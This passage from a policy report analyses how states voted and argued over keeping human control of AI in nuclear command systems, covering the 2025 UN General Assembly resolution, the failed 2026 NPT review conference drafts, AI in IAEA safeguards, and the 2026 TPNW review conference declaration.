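Australia was the only state under the American nuclear umbrella to vote for the draft and for both of the contested paragraphs. Its delegate told the committee on 30 October that the draft sent "an important demand signal" about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The delegate also valued the signal that other countries still expected openness about nuclear policies and doctrines, according to the United Nations transcript.

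Australia also had reservations. It regarded AI as neither good nor bad in itself and wanted the text to say more about the opportunities AI might offer. It also urged Mexico to keep working with the nuclear-weapon states, because they are the ones that have to manage the risks. These reservations reflect Australia's position as an ally of a nuclear-armed state, but it did not treat them as a reason to abstain.

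Japan had a similar reservation and did abstain. On 3 November its delegate said that the risks of AI had to be balanced against its opportunities, praised Mexico's revisions and offered to continue the dialogue. In line with that offer, Japan voted for paragraph 4, which would keep the subject on the agenda, and then abstained on the draft as a whole. Belgium and Canada voted the same way. Australia was the only other umbrella state to support paragraph 4.

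South Korea voted against the paragraph on technical weaknesses, along with France, Russia, the United States and four others, and then abstained on the whole draft. It was the only umbrella state to oppose any part of the text. Its delegate spoke on 3 November, but to explain a vote on a different resolution. Belarus, which relies on Russian nuclear weapons, also abstained, although Russia had urged other delegations to vote against.

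Reaching Critical Will's list includes no explanation from any of the 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons. One possible reason is in a statement that Australia read out on 31 October for itself and 22 other umbrella states, most of them in NATO. They had abstained on a resolution about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons because its language was incompatible with "our security arrangements". But Australia saw no such obstacle in Mexico's draft, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that the allies abstained because they did not want to vote for a text that all three of NATO's nuclear-armed members opposed, or to vote against human control.

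### Whether the Assembly should deal with this at all

An explanation of vote is a short statement in which a delegation gives the reasons for its vote. The committee's rules bar sponsors from explaining votes on their own proposals, so Mexico had to make its case on 30 October, before hearing most of the objections. Some of the best replies to those objections therefore come from states that voted in favour or from the wording of the resolution.

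Russia objected most directly to the forum. Its delegate thought it counterproductive to separate the nuclear side of AI from strategic stability as a whole, and wanted the subject discussed "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential". He also called the initiative premature because its sponsors were prejudging wider talks on military AI that had not yet produced results.

The American delegation had made a related objection to the separate resolution on military AI. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reported that the delegation called attempts to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The delegation did not repeat this about Mexico's draft, but the view very likely played some part in its vote.

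Mexico had argued that the Assembly needed to start addressing the problem because waiting could lead to "a catastrophic scenario". Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" after Mexico had worked hard to bring the two sides together. RSIS (2026) describes the vote as part of a continuing effort by non-nuclear-weapon states to shape the rules, not an attempt to settle them at once.

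The Russian argument has some force, because AI in conventional surveillance could threaten a state's missiles and submarines, and a rule about command systems would not prevent that. Pakistan's delegate developed the point further, warning that AI-enabled decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems could cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons, even if they were outside NC3.

However, a narrow resolution need not prevent a broader one, and the Assembly adopted both on the same day. Russia voted against the broader one too, which makes its call for an integrated approach less convincing. Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. Mexico's resolution also does not stop nuclear-armed states from holding their own talks. The American and Chinese presidents had already reached their understanding in Lima without the Assembly's help, and Russia could seek a similar one.

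The vote on paragraph 4 suggests that the forum mattered more to the opponents than their speeches imply. That paragraph only returns the subject to the Assembly a year later. It makes no claim about AI and no request of any nuclear-armed state, yet France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against it. The American delegation had a more general reason to dislike it, because on 3 November it had asked sponsors to bring their recurring nuclear resolutions only every two or three years, to avoid "the same contentious votes every year". That would not explain the other three votes, and the Assembly had never voted on this subject before.

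### Complaints about balance and definitions

France spoke on 31 October for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate's only stated reason for opposing the draft was that it did not sufficiently reflect "the potential benefits of the use of artificial intelligence applications". China thought certain paragraphs gave undue emphasis to the security risks of military AI. India suggested that AI could improve NC3, and its delegate said that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized".

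This is a fair criticism of the preamble. The sponsors mentioned the use of AI in verifying disarmament, but they could easily have added that a better warning system could reduce false alarms. Switzerland similarly said that the sponsors could have done more to show how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war.

The call for more balance is less persuasive as a reason to oppose the resolution. Switzerland and Australia also wanted more balance, but they voted in favour. Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses, which it found conceptually confused, and supported the rest. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could have done the same. The demand in paragraph 1 also does not depend on whether AI is mostly useful or mostly dangerous. A government that expects great benefits from AI in its warning systems can still keep people in control of them, and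 the Assembly did not ask any government to give up those benefits.

Some delegations also complained that the text's central terms had no agreed meaning. Russia said this of AI and human control. India agreed that there was no common understanding of concepts involved in NC3, and wanted further deliberation. Switzerland thought the sponsors had not considered what was specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

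The conduct of the states concerned, like the common understandings that the Assembly calls for in paragraph 3, offers an answer to the objection that the terms are undefined. India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, without waiting for an agreed definition of a human decision. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and China have also made their pledges without defining control. If the terms are clear enough for a government's own promise, they would seem to be clear enough for a non-binding recommendation. Russia has endorsed none of the pledges, so its objection is at least consistent with its conduct.

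Pakistan's votes were the most mixed. It supported the paragraph on technical weaknesses, making it the only nuclear-armed state to vote for any part of the draft in the committee. Its delegate said it had also voted for paragraph 4, but the official roll call records an abstention. Either way, Pakistan accepted the sponsors' account of what could go wrong with these systems and mainly disagreed about what the resolution should cover and how much states should publish.

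### The link with disarmament

The Assembly opens the resolution by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody will use them. It then presents its demands as temporary measures until the weapons are eliminated. No nuclear-armed state objected to this when explaining its vote on Mexico's draft, and the French, British and American statement began by affirming "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons".

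The three Western governments objected to disarmament language in other resolutions that day. They rejected any suggestion that the TPNW contributes to customary international law, and they declined to support five texts partly because these implied that any use of nuclear weapons would have devastating consequences for all humanity. China insisted that disarmament could not be separated from "the realities of international security". These positions may have made all four governments warier of Mexico's draft, but none of them gave these positions as reasons for their votes on it.

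Egypt, by contrast, thought that the sponsors had given up too much of their original support for disarmament. Iran and Zimbabwe voted in favour but added that reducing risk was no substitute for disarmament. Iran also stressed that states must never delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems.

Mexico had prepared for this criticism. When it introduced the draft, its delegate asked the committee to treat every measure in it as provisional until nuclear weapons were gone. This probably helped to secure the votes of the 54 TPNW parties, which would have been reluctant to endorse instructions for keeping nuclear weapons safely. It is unlikely to have lost many votes elsewhere, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States had accepted a sentence on human control in Seoul in 2024 that was also tied to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

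### Outside scrutiny of command systems

China was the most explicit about secrecy. Its delegate recognised "commendable elements" in the draft but said parts touched on sensitive issues such as NC3 and did not adequately address the legitimate concerns of nuclear-weapon states. China therefore abstained on the draft and on both contested paragraphs. Pakistan noted that nuclear-armed states have different practices for publishing information about their command systems, and thought the sponsors had overlooked this. Russia also called the subject extremely sensitive.

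Their concern is reasonable. A state that reveals how its warning software works may also reveal how to deceive it. For a state with a small arsenal, even a general description of how it would pass on orders after an attack could help an enemy prevent retaliation. Such a state has more to lose from openness than the United States, which already publishes a good deal.

But paragraph 2 concerns policy and doctrine, not technical information. Any reporting under it is voluntary, and the sponsors had added an exception for national security. China's own record shows how little such a statement needs to reveal. In 2024 it agreed with the United States that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without revealing anything about its radars or software. It later said in the committee that it had always maintained the "absolute safety and security, reliability and controllability"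 of its nuclear weapons. It could publish a similar statement about its command systems.

Australia and Iran, which agree on little else in nuclear diplomacy, both counted openness among the draft's merits. Australia argued that publishing doctrine builds the trust that disarmament requires. Iran wanted nuclear-weapon states to account for how they manage their arsenals until they eliminate them. The sponsors have not resolved the tension between these arguments. A nuclear-armed state may be willing to publish its doctrine to reassure a rival but not to satisfy other countries that claim a right to know it.

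### Voting against one's own pledge

France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but in 2025 they voted against a resolution demanding such control. Bjertén and Varella found "grave danger" in how nuclear-armed states and some of their allies voted.

France's statement explaining the three states' opposition also repeated their shared pledge on human control, so the vote does not show that they had changed their minds about it. The sponsors had acknowledged existing commitments in the preamble, which was one of the things Australia liked about the draft.

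Governments voted on the whole resolution, which contained more than the pledge. The Assembly also extended human control to command systems as a whole, asked nuclear-weapon states to write their commitments into published doctrine and turn them into working rules, and arranged to discuss the matter again. A government could believe in human control and still object to any of these additions.

The three states explained their votes by saying that the sponsors had neglected the benefits of AI. That reason fits their vote against the paragraph on technical weaknesses, but not their vote against returning to the subject in 2026, when the sponsors might have corrected the imbalance. If balance had been the main problem, the three could have abstained, as Japan did for that reason, or asked for a separate vote on paragraph 1 and supported it.

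A better explanation is that France and the United Kingdom are willing to make a promise about their nuclear forces but not to let other states set its terms. They did not oppose the Assembly's resolution on military AI in general, even though it set up three days of talks and Mexico's draft set up none, so they seem to have had no objection to the UN discussing AI. But Mexico's text concerned their own nuclear command systems, and states with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally had written it. This is an inference from their votes, and neither government has said so.

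The distinction matters to the sponsors because a government that makes a promise on its own initiative can decide what it means, and can narrow or withdraw it without consulting anyone. The states that voted for the resolution wanted nuclear-armed governments to be obliged to explain to them how they keep the promise. The vote gave these states a text to cite when they ask for an explanation, but it did not secure the agreement of any nuclear-armed government.

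The vote also placed very different governments on the same side. China, France, India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, have now said publicly, in one form or another, that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Three of them abstained and three voted against. Russia, Israel and North Korea, which have endorsed no such pledge, also voted against, and only Russia explained why.

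## AI in the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, 2023–2026

Mexico and its partners could win a vote in the General Assembly without the nuclear-armed states' support, but in NPT meetings they needed every party's consent to include any text on AI. In May 2026 the president of the review conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, put a call for human control into the first three drafts of the final document. He left it out of the fourth, and the conference ended a day later without adopting any draft.

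### Three committees without recommendations

The preparatory committees of 2023, 2024 and 2025 agreed on very little, as Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) recounts. In 2023 Iran, backed by Russia and Syria, kept the chair's summary off the committee's list of documents because the three thought it was biased against Iran. In 2024 the committee listed the chair's summary, but Russia insisted on a footnote saying it did not represent a consensus. The third committee, which met from 28 April to 9 May 2025, sent no recommendations to the review conference, although that was its main task.

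At first, delegates mentioned AI only in general terms. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, attributes this partly to a crowded agenda. The parties were already arguing about disarmament, the TPNW, Australia's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and attacks on nuclear power plants, and another contentious subject could have made consensus harder. She also thinks the nuclear-weapon states were reluctant to discuss what they regard as national security matters. The United States did raise AI in March 2023, but in the separate meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states, where it said that irresponsible use of AI in nuclear operations raised serious concerns.

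By 2025 more governments wanted to discuss the subject among all the treaty's parties. *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026) reports that Thailand warned the third committee of "catastrophic escalation" if states used AI in nuclear command, and that Kazakhstan warned of "miscalculation and misuse". The Holy See said that digital technology in command and early-warning systems created weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and that autonomous components made this worse.

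The chair circulated draft recommendations on 5 May and a revised version on 8 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2025). China objected to the phrase "meaningful human control", which it called poorly defined. El Salvador and others wanted the text to cover the benefits of new technology as well as the risks. The revised version, which Alvira quotes, omits the word "meaningful" and mentions both opportunities and risks. It states that nuclear-weapon states "must reaffirm their commitment" to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and their delivery systems.

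That wording was flawed because Russia had endorsed none of the existing pledges, so it had no commitment to reaffirm. The committee did not adopt the recommendations, but the disputes over how to define human control and how much to say about benefits both came back a year later.

### What the non-nuclear-armed states requested

South Korea made the most precise request of 2025. It wanted the review conference to call on all five nuclear-weapon states to endorse and implement the 2022 formula on human control issued by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six months later it abstained on Mexico's resolution, so an umbrella state could evidently ask for broad human control as long as its own allies had written the wording.

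The African Group went further in one respect, expressing deep concern about any attempt to use AI in managing nuclear weapons and demanding "full and meaningful human control" over the weapons and their delivery systems. Taken literally, this demand would cover a self-steering nuclear-armed drone, such as Russia's Poseidon, even if a person had ordered its launch. Indonesia also wanted meaningful and effective human control, and wanted new technology in these weapons to comply with international humanitarian law. Costa Rica and Brazil made less definite requests. Costa Rica wanted the rules of the non-proliferation regime to cover AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems, while Brazil asked the parties to consider how AI in command systems might affect the risk of nuclear conflict.

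The Stockholm Initiative submitted a paper on emerging technologies in April 2025. Alvira calls it the first document to formally examine their impact within the NPT. The sponsors asked for more awareness, dialogue and transparency, and described how new technologies could help with disarmament, its verification and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. South Korea told the committee that the paper also contained its request on human control.

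The most detailed demands on reporting are in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties*, a working paper of 25 March 2026. The paper asks the conference to encourage practical measures in eleven areas, including lower alert levels, communication lines that work in a crisis, and less entanglement between nuclear and conventional weapons. The item on technology repeats the group's 2021 text on minimising vulnerabilities almost word for word.

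In this paper, the sponsors called on the five nuclear-weapon states to report to the preparatory committee in 2028 on a set of general undertakings, which include agreeing "tangible measures" to reduce nuclear risks and publishing their doctrines. The item on technology is separate from these undertakings and comes later in the paper, in a list with no named addressee or deadline. A nuclear-weapon state could therefore have reported on a new hotline and left out its warning software. The sponsors also wanted the five to use a standard reporting form and to answer questions about their reports at one committee session in each cycle, where other parties could have asked about AI.

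| State or group | What it asked for | Addressee | Reporting attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Group, 2025 | Full and meaningful human control over weapons and delivery systems | States in general | None |
| South Korea, 2025 | Endorse and implement the 2022 formula at the earliest opportunity | The five nuclear-weapon states | None |
| Brazil, 2025 | Consider how AI in command systems affects nuclear risk | The NPT parties | None |
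| Stockholm Initiative, 2025 | Awareness, dialogue and transparency on emerging technologies; human control | The parties, and the five on human control | A general call for transparency |
| Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, 2026 | Fewer vulnerabilities from new technology, among eleven areas of risk reduction | None named for the list | The five report in 2028 on risk reduction in general |

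Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe support for human control at the start of the review conference as "unusually broad" and mention the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest of the groups. Ireland and New Zealand, both members of the New Agenda Coalition, focused on accountability and joined Switzerland in a working paper on transparency and reporting. Campaigners wanted more than any of these governments did. Reaching Critical Will argued that nuclear-armed states must not put AI into their command systems at all, and urged delegations to insist on meaningful human control.

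The main weakness of the governments' requests was how much they differed. South Korea wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to adopt an existing pledge, the African Group wanted a stricter one, Brazil wanted a discussion, and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative wanted progress on vulnerabilities it did not specify. None of them asked for a particular safeguard, such as a minimum time between a machine's warning and a launch. Their differences left the conference president to find a sentence they could all support and gave the nuclear-weapon states several versions to choose from.

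### What the nuclear-weapon states offered

The five nuclear-weapon states offered almost nothing on AI at the 2026 conference, and their main proposals on risk were for talks among themselves. The United States said it had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability, covering transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. China's director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, replied on 29 April that China had "no interest" in such talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), China saw the proposal as an American attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov also said after the conference that conditions for such a dialogue were lacking.

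Russia and China wanted to discuss the American and Russian arsenals rather than AI. New START had expired in February, and both governments urged Washington to consider Moscow's offer to observe the treaty's limits for another year. *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Belousov, 2026), a speech on disarmament, began with Russia's past reductions and its proposals for replacing lapsed treaties. Treaty limits would reduce the number of missiles without affecting the software used to advise a president on whether to launch them.

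The prospects for reporting were no better. At the 2024 committee, some of the five had been open to more transparency, but Russia said the proposals would turn the review process into "a tool for oversight and coercion". China argued that standard reports would favour the stronger powers at the expense of others' security. France, which had once promoted transparency, announced in early 2026 that it would stop disclosing details of its arsenal.

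The existing pledges of human control were therefore the most promising basis for a compromise. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had made one in some form. A sentence that only repeated those pledges would have required nothing new of these four governments, and the drafts moved toward such wording.

### Five drafts in seventeen days

Viet circulated his first version, the zero draft, on 6 May. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, describes it as relatively short, with 91 operative paragraphs in the style of a high-level declaration. Viet hoped that the main committees would negotiate on it, but delegations proposed many amendments based on their national positions. He issued revisions on 13, 17, 21 and 22 May.

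*NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unsigned, unofficial comparison in two parts, shows the changes between the first three versions of the draft. Its quotations match those that the United Nations and Elbahtimy published separately wherever they overlap.

| Draft | Human control | New technology | Reducing the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Over nuclear weapons, at all times | Agree measures on entangled forces and interference with command; AI not named | The five agree measures, such as low alert levels and more decision time |
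| Revision 1, 13 May | Over decisions to employ the weapons | The same, with AI named | The same, "without prejudice to national security" |
| Revision 2, 17 May | The same, "full and effective" | Agree measures on the risks of AI; make the most of benefits | Much the same |
| Revision 3, 21 May | None | Discuss risks and benefits | The five explore voluntary measures |
| Revision 4, 22 May | None | Discuss risks and benefits | Voluntary measures |

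In the zero draft, Viet proposed that the conference call for "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times". He also wanted the parties to hold evidence-based discussions and work towards agreed measures against the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces and against interference with communications and command. The passage did not mention AI. Many delegations supported the call for human control, but several said the draft dealt inadequately with AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

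Viet named AI in his first revision, probably in answer to that criticism. He also narrowed the pledge. The zero draft had applied human control to nuclear weapons in general, which a government could read as including their delivery systems or command. The revision applied "human control and involvement" only to "decisions to employ nuclear weapons", which is close to the wording that China and the United States had agreed in Lima. Viet added that the conference welcomed the statements the nuclear-weapon states had already made on the subject.

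In the second revision, described in the second part of *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), Viet strengthened the wording on human control, which now had to be "full and effective". But he weakened the substance by deleting the references to entangled forces and to interference with command, the passage's only mentions of the systems behind a decision. He also added that the parties should make the most of what new technologies could do for disarmament and non-proliferation. Several nuclear-armed states had criticised Mexico's resolution for neglecting such benefits, and El Salvador had asked for more balance in the NPT. It is unclear which delegation obtained this change.

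The passage on human control and AI disappeared in the third revision, early on 21 May. Viet had cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, so many other subjects lost text as well. The passage's only replacement was one item in a list of possible topics, "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, called this a clear setback for states that wanted to address AI in strategic decisions. The last version kept the item and still did not mention human control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

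The same revision also weakened the commitments on the risk of war. In the first three drafts, Viet had wanted the five to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war". His examples included the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and procedures that give leaders more time to decide. In the third revision, the five would only "explore voluntary measures", and Viet added that no measure suited every case. Elbahtimy expected this to disappoint Switzerland and the other middle powers that had pressed for a common framework throughout the conference. The last version also omitted a call for the five to renounce first use, which Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026) credited to pressure from China, the Non-Aligned Movement and campaigners.

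One firm objection was enough to block the AI passage, and the best evidence suggests that it came from Russia. InDepthNews (2026) reported that Russia alone had opposed the passage in the earlier drafts, which fits Russia's complaint to the First Committee in 2025 about undefined terms. Elbahtimy wrote more generally of states reluctant to accept binding constraints on military AI, so other governments may have had doubts they did not press.

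If the InDepthNews report is right, the other four did not oppose the NPT passage, although none of them had supported Mexico's resolution. By then the passage concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons and welcomed their own statements, so they had no reason to fear that other states would use it to question them about their command systems. Non-nuclear-armed states could probably have won the four's agreement, but only to a sentence that added little to what the four had already promised.

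The last 2026 draft was even weaker on technology than the one Russia blocked in 2022. It made dialogue on the subject one of several voluntary options, whereas the 2022 draft would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to more of it.

In return, Viet's third revision would have given the non-nuclear-weapon states a chance to question the five nuclear-weapon states. Each of the five would have had its own session at future review conferences, where other parties could examine its national report. The UN's disarmament office would have collected their questions in advance. Some delegations had been asking for this kind of exchange since at least 2024. Elbahtimy called it the most concrete element of the draft and noted that the five had been reluctant to accept it. A party could have asked Russia or the United States, for example, which functions in its warning systems it reserved for people.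 The state could have given an unhelpful answer or declined to answer, but it would have had to do so in front of the other parties.

### Why the conference failed

The immediate dispute was about Iran. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran in early 2026 and had attacked its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. Paragraph 15 of the final draft stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected this language and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage about the attacks.

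Viet put the paragraph in square brackets, which usually show that negotiators have not agreed on a text. He spent 22 May in consultations, and that evening he told the conference that there was no consensus and did not submit the document for adoption. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he said, adding that he thought he had made some progress. He later insisted that no state had formally blocked the document, because he had never put it forward.

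The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the fourth revision and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Iran's delegate accused the two countries that had attacked it of misusing the conference. Viet called the paragraph on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure but mentioned difficulties with more than one section. The parties also had reason to dislike what he had removed to make the text acceptable, which included references to North Korea's weapons programme, the American and Russian arms treaties, and the inspectors' safety principles for the occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blamed the five nuclear-weapon states' intransigence for the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament.

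AI seems to have played no part in the failure. Viet had removed the disputed passage a day before the end, and the last version had only the paragraph on Iran in brackets. None of the closing statements that the United Nations summarised dealt with AI. South Korea, which had asked for human control a year earlier, used its closing statement to regret the silence on North Korea. The European Union, an observer, spoke about Ukraine, North Korea and China's nuclear build-up.

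The order of events suggests that Viet gave up the passage on AI to help secure a consensus, which the parties then failed to reach because of a different issue. Delegations had little chance to restore the passage. When Viet presented the third revision, he asked them to decide whether they could accept the text, not how they would improve it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026). If he had kept the passage, Russia might have become a second obstacle to consensus, though nobody tested whether it would have rejected the whole document over it.

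The failure hurt states that wanted limits on AI less than it might appear. If the parties had adopted the last draft, they would have agreed by consensus on a text that omitted human control, only months after 118 states had voted for human control in New York. Nuclear-weapon states could then have cited the newer, milder text. The greater loss was the procedure for questioning the five nuclear-weapon states. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. China called this selective and Russia also rejected it, so the section lapsed with the rest of the draft. The next review conference is due in 2031.

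### Beginning with safeguards

A year before this outcome, Sanaa Alvira, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, argued that NPT parties should begin with less divisive uses of AI. She proposed its use in safeguards, the inspections and other checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

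Alvira's argument starts from the consensus rule. The nuclear-weapon states are likely to resist any detailed discussion of AI in their command systems, and a quarrel over it could damage an already fragile process. But if the parties ignored AI, the treaty would fall behind technology that increasingly affects their obligations. Safeguards are a possible starting point because the IAEA already uses some AI and needs more of it. Its workload is growing with the number of nuclear power programmes, while its regular budget is stagnant. More efficient inspections should be in every party's interest. Alvira thinks governments that got used to discussing AI in safeguards might later take up harder subjects, if the political will developed.

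The practical case for using AI in IAEA inspections is good. The agency had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in 2021, and software could reduce the time inspectors spend reviewing footage. Trained models could flag new construction in satellite images, which analysts now have time to check for only some sites. They could also translate documents and find ones that a keyword search would miss. The agency has a robot that floats across storage pools to check spent fuel, though it is not yet fully autonomous. Alvira regards all of these as aids to inspectors, who would still make the judgements.

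She proposed that an independent group of technical experts from universities and civil society study the risks and benefits of new technologies and share its results with all governments. Schiff and Ashtakala, two researchers at a Washington institute, made a similar case in January 2026. They wanted France, the United Kingdom and the United States to work with the Vienna Group of Ten, a set of mostly Western states without nuclear weapons, to promote a technical dialogue on AI in verification and a centre to train power-plant operators in developing countries.

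None of this would change how a nuclear-armed state uses AI in its command systems. The parties could agree on rules for reviewing camera footage, and a government could still let a model filter its missile warnings. The benefits and burdens would also be uneven, because the NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their nuclear material, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states accept them voluntarily and only at some civilian sites. Better inspection software would therefore mainly increase scrutiny of states without nuclear weapons. Alvira acknowledges that many of these states are wary of strengthening non-proliferation without matching progress on disarmament.

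She also concedes that AI is political and that "depoliticising" it can sound like a contradiction. Governments would want to know who could see the data they gave to a model, whether the model treated all countries alike, and who was responsible if it wrongly suggested cheating. She answers that states can keep their political differences and still cooperate on a clearly defined technical problem. Scientists from rival countries often do so in AI research.

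The 2026 conference offers evidence for and against Alvira's position. The only wording on technology that lasted through the final revisions was about discussing "risks and benefits", the balanced approach she recommends. But safeguards proved controversial. The parties failed to agree largely because of Iran, whose compliance with safeguards was in dispute and whose inspected facilities had come under attack. An AI tool that flagged a suspicious building in Iran would have become part of that dispute.

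Governments could apply some of what they learned from safeguards to nuclear command, because both involve searching for something very rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the IAEA's 1,300 cameras each produce 1,000 short clips a day and that software wrongly flags one innocent clip in 10,000. Inspectors would receive about 130 false alarms a day and perhaps no real ones for years. Like officers who watch for missiles, they would have to learn how to stay attentive, how to test the software without real examples of what it is meant to detect, and when to overrule it.

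An inspector who doubts an alarm, however, can request more images or visit the site next week, while a president may have less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond to a warning. Diplomats could learn from safeguards how to discuss error rates and human review, but not whether a person can exercise real control in a few minutes. Alvira's proposal also has no step that leads from safeguards to military systems, so the five nuclear-weapon states could welcome the technical talks indefinitely without discussing their own systems. Non-nuclear-weapon states could reduce that risk by agreeing to such talks only if the same experts also used general methods, and no secret data, to examine how armed forces test warning software.

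## The ban treaty and the General Assembly in 2026

After the NPT conference ended without an agreed text in May 2026, non-nuclear-armed states had two forums left that year in which no nuclear-armed state could block them. One was the General Assembly, which had voted for human control the previous December. The other was the first review conference of the TPNW, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the treaty's parties adopted by consensus a declaration that included AI.

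### Scientific advice and shared sponsors

The TPNW does not mention AI. It bans nuclear weapons outright, so its drafters had no reason to specify how a government should command them. But at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the parties set up a Scientific Advisory Group to keep them informed about nuclear weapons, the risks they pose and the effects of using them. That mandate easily covers the risks of AI in warning systems.

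The group reported in 2023, and the parties received an update for their third meeting, in March 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Third Meeting of States Parties* also lists a Mexican paper on how to review the group's mandate. Scientific advice was not a central item at that meeting, where the agenda listed it under "other matters", after the elimination of weapons, help for victims and national legislation (United Nations, 2025).

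Austria, Mexico and Kazakhstan, which presided over the first three TPNW meetings in 2022, 2023 and 2025, also took the issue of AI to the General Assembly. Seven months after the third meeting, they and three other TPNW parties submitted the draft that became resolution 80/23. They could have written a stricter text within their own treaty, but they probably chose the Assembly because nuclear-armed states vote there and often explain their votes, and would not have attended a TPNW meeting.

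### What the review conference adopted

According to *TPNW First Review Conference*, by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the conference was meant to assess how well the treaty was advancing its goals, including the action plan that the parties had adopted in Vienna. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, presided over the conference.

The treaty's 75 parties and 26 signatories attended, along with 46 observers, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Observers can speak but not take part in decisions. Japan did not attend, even as an observer. Karim reports that, the day before the conference opened, Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor of the Hiroshima bombing, criticised the Japanese government for its absence.

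In their declaration, the parties warned that nuclear weapons could become more dangerous if states put AI and other new technologies into "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The mention of early warning is useful because a government could argue that Resolution 80/23, which covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), does not apply to early-warning satellites or radar stations, although most definitions of NC3 include them.

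The parties' request differs from the Assembly's in two other ways, if the Associated Press paraphrased it accurately. The parties addressed all nuclear-armed states, whereas it is unclear whether the "nuclear-weapon States" in resolution 80/23 include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They also asked for human control of the weapons, while the Assembly demanded control and oversight of the command systems. A reporter may have shortened the phrase, so this second difference may not be meaningful.

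The parties decided by consensus, so none objected, not even Fiji and Mongolia, the only TPNW parties that had abstained on Mexico's draft in the First Committee a year earlier. Fourteen other parties did not vote on that draft. If all sixteen voted for a future resolution on the subject, the 115 votes of October 2025 would become 131 without any umbrella or nuclear-armed state changing its position. Reminding delegations that missed the vote may be the easiest way for the sponsors to enlarge their majority.

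The rest of the declaration makes it unsuitable for recruiting umbrella states. The parties rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also said it was imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine immediately. Australia, which depends on American nuclear weapons, could vote for Mexico's resolution because the Assembly had asked only for human control pending disarmament, but it could hardly endorse human control in a declaration that also rejects Australian defence policy as a fallacy. The parties did promise "dialogue with states both party and not party to the treaty", which leaves room to raise AI with umbrella states separately.

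### Nine decisions and a permanent advisory group

The parties also took nine decisions. Under the best-reported one, the UN will manage a programme that matches communities harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons with offers of help from governments, private organisations and others. The parties also wanted an international trust fund but postponed it, so Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) describes long-term financing as unresolved.

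The parties also made the 15-member Scientific Advisory Group permanent, according to *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, an analysis on a personal blog (Perera, 2026). Perera adds that they mentioned resolution 80/23 alongside the risks of AI, created a committee to work on the trust fund and adopted guidelines on helping victims of different ages and genders. None of the decisions described in these accounts gives the advisory group a task on AI.

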